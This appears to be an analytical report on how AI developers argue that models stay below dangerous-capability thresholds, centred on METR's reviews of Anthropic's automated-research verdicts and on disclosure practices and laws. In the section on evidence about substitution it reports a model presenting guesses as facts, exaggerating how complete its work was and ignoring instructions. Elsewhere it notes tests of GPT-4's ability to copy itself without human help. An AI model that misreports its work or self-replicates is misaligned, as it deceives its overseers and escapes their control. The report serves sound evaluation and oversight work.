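The claim that dangerous ability will appear first in AI research has some merit, because AI researchers work on computers, can test many ideas quickly, and know better than anyone how to get the most out of a model. But other fields have some of these advantages too. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity but below High in AI self-improvement. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and breaking into computers is not the same as automating a whole field of research.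 Still, the ratings are a reason not to assume that AI research will always come first.

The other unsupported step is premise 4. METR pointed out that AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. This wouldn't be full automation, but it could speed up progress enormously. A model might create the danger that Anthropic described without being able to replace every kind of researcher, and the survey didn't ask about that.

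### Why METR still agreed

METR relied on evidence from outside the risk report. It had measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in its own tests, and people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field. Anthropic also gave METR unpublished details of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this information helpful, but not enough by itself to show that the risk was very low.

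The absence of reports is good evidence against full automation, which would be hard to hide. It is weaker evidence against a large acceleration inside one company, because outsiders would see little except more frequent releases. Anthropic published its verdict in February, before anyone had months of public experience with the model. The verdict was probably true then, but some of the best evidence for it came later.

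### Revisions and the power of veto

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The original covers the risk report as it then stood, and is the version METR recommends reading. The grades above come from the updated version, which takes into account two changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would explain that one respondent never directly answered the crucial question, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements. METR raised its grade for adequacy of information because these changes would make Anthropic's description of its survey accurate. The changes would address neither the missing argument about the proxy nor the possibility of acceleration without full automation.

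Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review or veto the whole review. It made no redactions. It let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed if none appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

The review also shows how slow this kind of scrutiny is. METR began its review in early March and published it in May. By then Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that neither the risk report nor the review covered.

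### A threshold with two conditions

Anthropic had changed its threshold by the time it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1. The August 2026 risk report has a section on the update, and Anthropic gives the new conditions in the model's system card. A model meets the threshold if it could fully substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. A "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress also meets the threshold if it is probably due to the automation of AI research.

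The staff survey had asked about replacing one entry-level researcher. Replacing all of them is much harder, so Anthropic can more easily show that a model is unable to do it. The condition about acceleration is harder to rule out, because it can be met while every researcher still has a job. A company could also meet it through the combined effect of several models, better tools and staff who have learned to use them, so it isn't really a claim about a single model.

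Anthropic's argument about Mythos 5.1 is:

1. Mythos 5.1 is not close to substituting for Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. (stated)
2. Dramatic acceleration would mean a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, attributable to AI. (implied)
3. Anthropic does not observe such a doubling. (stated)
4. If it were happening, Anthropic would observe it. (supplied)
5. Therefore, Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold. (stated)

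### Evidence about substitution

Anthropic gives the most weight to its staff's experience of using Mythos 5.1 extensively before the release. They found that the model often presented guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, and ignored important instructions. It sometimes repeated an action that wasn't working or destroyed its own work. Anthropic says these weaknesses are milder than those of some earlier models, and publishes no specific examples of them.

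Anthropic also ran a test called CoBench, based on problems that its engineers had solved. The model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from before the engineers solved the problem, and has to find the root cause. Another model compares its answer with the cause that the engineers identified. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. This argument has the right form for a verdict of inability, because it specifies a skill that any replacement would need and a cut-off score.

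However, the cut-off is only Anthropic's estimate, and the test may not rank models correctly. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic's impression was that it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have run shorter investigations, but doubts that this affected its score much.

METR also tested Mythos 5.1. The model did much better than Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on the NanoGPT speedrun, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. It was still below expert level on a test of open-ended research and a test of conceptual reasoning. METR concluded that the model probably could not "fully and reliably" automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR's findings, together with the daily experience and CoBench, support premise 1 well.

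### Evidence about acceleration

Anthropic tracks the pace of progress by combining scores from many benchmarks into one index. It adapted the index from the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index and set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 points.

| Model | Index score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
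| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

All three are above the line that Anthropic drew through its best models from before Mythos Preview. Anthropic interprets this as a single jump with Mythos Preview, after which progress continued at the old rate. Progress could instead have become faster and stayed faster. These scores don't show which happened, because the models are about a point apart and each range covers roughly ten points.

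Anthropic's other measures of acceleration might settle the question, but the company redacted many of them from the August risk report. It says they show no sustained doubling due to AI, but admits that they lag behind events and that it "would have difficulty measuring very recent acceleration". These limits undercut premise 4, on which the second half of the verdict depends.

Anthropic writes in the card's summary that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment. METR agreed that the model probably couldn't automate long projects. But it also found that the speedrun result fitted "an above-trend increase in specific capabilities" useful for AI research, whereas Anthropic describes the model's effect on its research as "in line with current trends". As with Opus 5.5, METR did not check compliance with the threshold or assess how Anthropic calculates acceleration.

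### How much of METR's criticism Anthropic answered

The new argument directly addresses acceleration short of full automation, the most important omission from the Opus 4.6 argument. It also no longer uses a staff survey as its main evidence. CoBench is a clear improvement because outsiders can compare later scores with its 85% cut-off.

But Anthropic says the most significant factor is still the judgement of its staff. METR could criticise the survey in detail because there were 16 answers to a fixed question. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic doesn't say how many people contributed to the judgement, what it asked them or whether any disagreed.

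Anthropic still gives no argument for the proxy claim. Its description of the danger includes energy, robotics and weapons development, but everything it cites in this part of the card concerns AI research. Its separate tests on biological and chemical weapons cover some of what is missing.

METR had also recommended indicators that would reveal a change early, such as the efficiency of algorithms over time. Anthropic tracks some leading indicators, but outsiders can't see most of them.

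### METR's assessment of October 2026

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a small METR team investigated whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed data on computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

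Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports how uncertain the figure is:

| Estimate of the speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times | METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index |
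| 1.5 to 2.8 times | The same analysis, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks varies |
| 1.3 to 3 times | Values that would not have surprised the team, given all its evidence |

Lorica adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR based its overall judgement partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so readers can't tell how much that evidence should narrow the range.

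METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

The unreleased models affect how one reads Anthropic's index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. METR was more cautious, but it too found a lasting change more plausible once it included them. For Mythos 5.1 and its recent predecessors, Anthropic had cited index scores only for released models, so readers of the card could not have checked Anthropic's interpretation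 against the most relevant data.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also reviewed Anthropic's statements about automated research in its August risk report. In the public version, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its research was not yet moving twice as fast.

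The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

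"Less than two" accurately reported Anthropic's central estimate. But it was misleading as a verdict that the model lacked the capability, because Anthropic considered it plausible that it had passed the limit and so couldn't rule that out. Had Anthropic used OpenAI's wording for cybersecurity, it would have written that it could not rule out a doubling.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Anthropic had not stated that possibility so plainly in public. Seven weeks after 15 July, it released Mythos 5.1 with a verdict that the threshold had not been crossed.

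The terms of this review were better than those in the spring. Anthropic could redact unpublished information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether they affected its findings. For the larger assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

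### From more code to faster research

Anthropic has reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. People disagree about what this means for research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, estimated the effect with a standard economic formula:

*R* = *C*ᵃ × *N*¹⁻ᵃ

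Here *R* is a researcher's output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is everything else research requires, such as planning and reading, and *a* is the importance of code. If code accounts for half the work and AI doesn't help with the rest, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. But AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and people may ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. If the new code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is barely useful, the real increase is about 2.7 times rather than eight, and the researcher's output rises only 1.6 times. Kwa accepts that such effects could bring the figure below two, but considers it unlikely.

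Doubling researchers' productivity less than doubles the pace of AI progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding to estimate how much more productive labour has become. She estimates that if the overall pace of progress has doubled without faster growth in computing power, software must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally for finding those improvements, labour must have become four to nine times as productive (the squares of two and three). She raises this to about ten, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and later ones take more work.

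Kwa's 2.8 is well below that. Both calculations could still be right, because Kwa used figures from the spring and assumed that AI helps only with coding. By October, AI may also have been speeding up other parts of research. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Alternatively, METR may have overestimated the overall speed-up or AI's share of it.

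Cotra notes that her figure is close to estimates by Anthropic's staff. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, with good reason. Staff had earlier reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, which METR suspected was too high. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from shortly before Mythos Preview was announced, put the speed-up in research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI at only about 1.6 times.

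The code figures are also limited as evidence of faster research because AI is better at some parts of research than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as able to match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. Ten times as many experiments won't produce ten times as much progress if people still have to decide which ones are worth running.

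### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Cotra concludes that the condition about dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed". She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. As she paraphrases the policy, the condition requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase plausibly be due to AI rather than to computing power or other inputs. METR's main findings closely match both requirements.

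A defender of Anthropic's verdict could point out that METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, so the policy's baseline could be higher than METR's, which would make the speed-up smaller. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy is about capabilities overall.

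The answer may even depend on how one attributes the increase. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the gain, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which falls short of the "AI-attributable 2×" in the system card. But under Cotra's paraphrase, the whole speed-up counts as long as AI is plausibly the reason for it.

However, the policy as she describes it also applies if Anthropic *expects* a doubling. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the company argues mainly from what it has observed, using measures it knows are slow. A company that sees its research accelerating could expect a doubling before those measures show one.

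Later documents suggest that the margin, if there is one, is small. Mowshowitz notes an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September with the same verdict, and one of about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such a filing, so the phrase is not an admission, but it is a more useful warning than "does not cross". METR was uncertain even about full automation for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, though it still thought that unlikely.

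The verdict on Mythos 5.1 depends on two claims. There is good evidence that the model can't replace Anthropic's researchers, but only weak evidence that AI hasn't doubled the pace of their work. Crossing the threshold could trigger the full external review that Anthropic has promised, whereas METR's reviews in 2026 went ahead because Anthropic chose to allow them.

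## How openly the reports reason, from 2023 to 2026

Outsiders can check a verdict only as far as the developer writes its reasoning down. A garage that writes "brakes fine" on the bill may be right, but the customer learns only the mechanic's opinion. If the mechanic writes "pads 7 mm, replace below 3 mm", the customer can measure the pads, look up the limit and see what would change the advice. Eight yes-or-no questions show which kind of note a developer has written:

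1. **Threshold:** does the developer quote the threshold, or at least state its substance?
2. **Pathway:** does it explain how the ability would lead to harm?
3. **Cut-off:** does it say what test result would be a sign of concern?
4. **Justification:** does it explain why the cut-off is where it is?
5. **Elicitation:** does it say how testers tried to get the model's best performance?
6. **Human comparison:** does it say how people did on the same tests?
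7. **Confidence:** does it say how sure it is, or what makes it less sure?
8. **Reversal:** does it name a result that would change the verdict?

It is best to score one verdict at a time, because developers often explain one much better than another in the same card. If a verdict relies on several kinds of evidence, the answers should be about the evidence the developer gives most weight. A high score means only that a reader can look for weak points in the argument without guessing what it was. The verdict may still be false, or the argument bad.

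### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card in March 2023, before any of the three developers had a safety framework. It had asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began, to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. In a preliminary assessment, ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at autonomous replication. OpenAI added that ARC had not fine-tuned the model or tested the final version, and that a reliable judgement would require both.

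OpenAI had a framework and a rating for each category by the time it published the GPT-4o card in August 2024. It rated the model Low in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy, and borderline Medium in persuasion. With ten attempts at each challenge, GPT-4o solved 19% of high-school-level hacking challenges, none at college level and 1% at professional level.

| Question | GPT-4: autonomous replication | GPT-4o: cybersecurity |
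|---|---|---|
| Threshold | No: none existed yet | No: mentions the Medium level without quoting it |
| Pathway | No: describes self-copying, not the harm that would follow | No: lists hacking skills, not attacks |
| Cut-off | No: reports only that the model was ineffective | No: gives scores alone |
| Justification | No: no cut-off to justify | No: no cut-off to justify |
| Elicitation | Yes: the program around the model, and the lack of fine-tuning | Yes: tools, rounds of tool use and attempts |
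| Human comparison | No: no human results | No: levels of difficulty, but no human scores |
| Confidence | Yes: calls the finding preliminary | No: states the rating without qualification |
| Reversal | No: lists missing tests, not results | No: names none |

OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o is more systematic than its 2023 card but scores lower on openness. In 2023 OpenAI said its argument lacked proper elicitation and a test of the final model. In 2024 it reported a rating instead of discussing such gaps. The verdict on GPT-4o was still easy to believe, because the model failed 99% of the professional-level hacking challenges. Low test scores need little explanation, so the missing discussion started to matter only as models' scores rose.

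### One card from each developer in 2025

The 2025 verdicts in the next table concern biological weapons or, for Google, weapons of mass destruction in general. For Anthropic, the table uses the verdict on Claude Sonnet 4, because Anthropic could not rule out that the larger Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

| Question | o3 (April): below High | Claude Sonnet 4 (May): below the predecessor of CB-1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June): below the critical level |
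|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Yes: meaningful help to novices with known threats | Yes: significant help to people with basic training | Yes: significant help to a low-resourced actor |
| Pathway | No: nothing on how scores translate into help | Yes: threat models for biological weapons | No: mentions "key bottleneck stages" but describes none |
| Cut-off | No: gives scores alone | Yes: for many of the tests | No: an alert threshold without a figure |
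| Justification | No: no cut-off to justify | No: mostly unexplained | No: no figure to justify |
| Elicitation | Yes: scaffolding and prompting, in general terms | Yes: versions with and without safety training | No: not for the published tests |
| Human comparison | Yes: expert scores | Yes: expert scores | No: only earlier Gemini models |
| Confidence | No: "on the cusp" says how close, not how sure | No: states the verdict without qualification | No: states the verdict without qualification |
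| Reversal | No: names no result | No: names no result | No: names no result |

Anthropic has the most yes answers of the three, with five, but that count slightly overstates how openly it reasoned. As AI Lab Watch complained, Anthropic mostly didn't say what its cut-offs meant or which tests the verdict depended on, and the reviewer thought two of the cut-offs were "absurd". Anthropic also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which is weak reassurance because Opus 4 may itself be over the threshold.

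Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti compared the same three cards in more detail in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They used STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that McCaslin helped write. For most tests, two of them separately judged whether the developer met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and invited the companies to object.

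Of the 23 criteria, 16 were satisfied at least partly by one or more developers, and eight were satisfied fully. But for any single test, OpenAI at least partly satisfied no more than 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. So each company could improve a great deal just by copying what its rivals already do.

None of the companies met the other seven criteria, which include giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and saying what would falsify the conclusion. The missing sample question matters most for private tests. For example, Anthropic reported a score on 33 questions about biological weapons, but a reader can't tell whether the questions required planning an attack or only recalling facts.

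Reed and colleagues also showed how much one omission can change a reader's conclusion. When they added human experts' scores to Google's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. The experts had answered a harder version of one test, so that comparison favors the model. With the expert scores included, the same results are evidence against the verdict, or at least results Google would have to explain.

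The format of a test can hide progress in a similar way. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct answer. SecureBio later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1 on the harder version, where the model must pick every correct answer. OpenAI had disclosed the format but had not said that it might hide a difference between the models.

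STREAM covers what a developer writes about its tests, and the study left out red-teaming and trials with people, so it gives little information about who did the testing or under what terms. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined those questions in 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, which developers and outside testers wrote between 2023 and 2025. They scored nine elements from 0 (missing) to 2 (comprehensive). The score measures only disclosure, so a tester who admitted and justified having no outside review would score 2 on that element.

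| What the reports cover | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they did it | 1.15 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How testers were chosen and paid | 0.15 |
| All nine elements | 0.86 |

Only three of the 20 reports included any information on how the testers were chosen and paid, and only seven included any on their access to the model, computing power, time or money. These gaps affect how much an outside test can support a verdict. Testers' failure to get dangerous help from a model means much less after a week with a version that kept refusing than after three months with one that never refused. Practice also varied within companies. For example, four Google DeepMind documents scored from 0.56 to 1.44.

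### The cards of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both released large cards in September 2026 with verdicts about the higher of their two biological thresholds.

| Question | GPT-6 Astra: not Critical | Claude Mythos 5.1: below CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Yes: sets the Critical level apart from High | Yes: describes CB-2 |
| Pathway | Yes: the main obstacles to an attack, such as laboratory automation | Yes: experts' scenarios, judged for feasibility |
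| Cut-off | Yes: on all four tests | No: none for the expert judgements it weighs most |
| Justification | Yes: internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | No: no cut-off to justify |
| Elicitation | Yes: includes a version trained not to refuse | Yes: who took part, for how long and with which version |
| Human comparison | No: few human results to compare with | Yes: 57 specialists on a design task, and specialist teams |
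| Confidence | Yes: admits that three cut-offs were difficult to set | Yes: somewhat less sure because of the version tested |
| Reversal | No: a score above a cut-off would only lead to more deliberation | No: cannot yet specify which tests would decide |

OpenAI's score has risen from three to six since o3. Anthropic's score is still five, but the items it meets have changed. It now says how confident it is, but no longer gives cut-offs for the evidence that matters most.

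In November, OpenAI improved its reporting further. The GPT-6.2 card separates the tests OpenAI used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results the rating depends on. One of AI Lab Watch's complaints about Anthropic in 2025 was that readers had to guess this. OpenAI also labels some tests exploratory. One of these, which Turner describes, asks the model to predict the results of 21 unpublished biology experiments. Without the label, a reader might wonder what score would have changed the rating.

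Google's 2026 documents differ so much that a single score for all of them would be misleading. In the February card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google explained its cyber verdict in a few sentences. The passage that ConductAtlas preserves contains no score, no cut-off and no explanation of "the levels of uplift required" to reach the critical level. In October, Google organised its long report on Gemini 4 Argon around several of the eight questions. The report has sections on threat models and elicitation for cyberattacks and manipulation, and a section on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control. Listing assumptions is especially useful because Staufer and colleagues found them in only 12 of the 20 reports they reviewed.

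Outside testers have also become more open about the conditions of their tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that SecureBio first got access to the model on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. It also describes the safeguards on each version. One version had no biological safeguards, so refusals can't explain that version's results. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological ability rather than a distinct jump. With these details, a reader can give that finding more weight than a bare statement that outsiders tested the model, though the testers had little time.

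### Where openness has gone backwards

A developer can answer more of the eight questions than before and still leave out a doubt it had already admitted. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that it considered LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, saturated and "no longer" a valid way to rule out danger. Three months later, it reported that the Claude 4 models scored below the cut-off on the same test. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic didn't repeat its earlier doubt or explain why the test was informative again. Someone who read only the newer card would count the result as evidence of inability. The eight questions don't cover this kind of omission, but looking up each important test in the previous card can reveal it.

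Sometimes a model launched without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one in late March of that year, which critics said broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published a short card in April, which an AI governance expert criticised as meagre. Even the fuller June version has only one yes in the table.

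OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because, as Fortune reported, it did not consider the model "a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The implied argument, like Google's for Gemini 3 Flash, relies on the assessment of a stronger model. But GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, the last comparable model with a published rating. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it made a similar comparison openly, writing that the model was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. Readers can at least use the evidence on Fable 5 to check whether the comparison holds in each area.

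Missing cards are still a problem. On 10 November 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that Google was releasing its newest model to businesses, developers, scientists and consumers. The model's card was still missing 13 days later.

A long safety case spread over several documents can also be hard to reconstruct. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* points out that Google split its case for Gemini 3 Pro between a model card, a safety report and a supplement on methods, and argues that the form of such documents affects what a reader can test. Each of the three may be clear by itself, but the reader has to piece the argument together and, when a step is missing from one, check whether it appears in another.

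### Cut-offs or judgement

The largest change is that developers have replaced many concrete cut-offs with overall judgement. Anthropic compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 50% cut-off on long software problems, but by 2026 it gave most weight to its staff's experience. Google removed the tenfold saving from its definition of the critical level for cyberattacks. Saturation explains much of this, because a cut-off is useless once every new model passes it. Anthropic also changed its policy. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, this was the first model Anthropic assessed under a version of the policy that puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall level of risk.

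One can see this as greater honesty. The old cut-offs often looked more scientific than they were, since nobody had shown that a model scoring 49% was safe and one scoring 51% was not. Developers could also choose convenient numbers, or dismiss a result above the cut-off by calling the test unimportant. A company that says its verdict is a judgement, and describes its doubts, gives a truer picture of what it knows. Readers learn far more from the CB-2 case for Mythos 5.1 than from OpenAI's 2025 verdict on o3, although neither has a cut-off.

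But it is much harder for outsiders to hold a developer to a judgement than to a published cut-off. If a developer publishes a cut-off of 50% and its next model scores 60%, everyone can see that it has to respond. A developer that relies on staff experience can say of each new model that its staff remain unconvinced that it is dangerous, and no outsider can tell whether their standard has changed. Publishing a cut-off also lets outsiders see when it is a bad one, which is how AI Lab Watch could call two of Anthropic's absurd.

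For anyone checking verdicts, this loss outweighs the gain in candour, because a reader can allow for a crude number but can do little with a judgement whose basis is private. A developer that relies on judgement can still answer the eighth question. Before its tabletop exercise, Anthropic could have said that if the generalist teams beat the specialists, it would place Mythos 5.1 above CB-2 or at least double the number of outside experts. Neither commitment requires a test that models can't saturate. No card in the tables contains such a commitment.

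### Company policies

Developers' policies now call for more reasoning than they used to. In a post about its revised framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said its assessments would include systematic identification of risks and "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Neither this statement nor OpenAI's promise to publish its reasoning specifies how detailed the reasoning must be, so Google's few sentences on Gemini 3.1 Pro may satisfy its policy as well as the long report on Argon does.

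Anthropic's periodic risk reports include more of the reasoning than system cards, which can consist mostly of results. A risk report is meant to argue for a conclusion about risk, so readers would notice if the argument were missing. One report set out Anthropic's claims about automated research, which allowed METR to grade them one by one. Anthropic still redacts some of the evidence.

### What the laws require

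Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, company policies and voluntary standards, and found that most gave little guidance on how to report an evaluation. Several newer rules go further, but they differ in how much reasoning a developer must write down and who can read it.

**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and how they review those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can.

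The law therefore covers the threshold and the result, but it doesn't expressly require developers to explain how one follows from the other. A developer could arguably comply with a short list of scores and the words "below the threshold". SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies a reason to keep their public wording close to what they believe.

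**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Neither requirement makes a developer explain why it placed a given model below a threshold, since a framework sets out reasoning before anyone has tested that model and an incident report comes after something has gone wrong.

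**Illinois's SB 315** also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits give companies a practical reason to write down their reasoning, because an outsider will ask for it. They will help less if auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, since a vague framework is easy to follow. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows "holistic judgment", which is compatible with almost any rating.

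**The EU Code of Practice** for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most demanding of these rules. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the European Union's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Before releasing a model that could pose systemic risks, a signatory must write a report justifying in detail why those risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it has allowed. The signatory must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which is the closest any rule here comes to requiring developers to name a result that would change the verdict.

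The Code also calls for developers to report how testers elicited the model's capabilities and scored its performance and, where applicable, how its scores compare with people's. It requires a random sample of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which would fill the gap Reed and colleagues found when they looked for sample questions. A developer that followed the Code fully would answer most of the eight questions.

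However, the full report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, not the public. Signatories have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive material. An outsider may therefore know that a developer has written down what would overturn its verdict but be unable to find out what the developer wrote.
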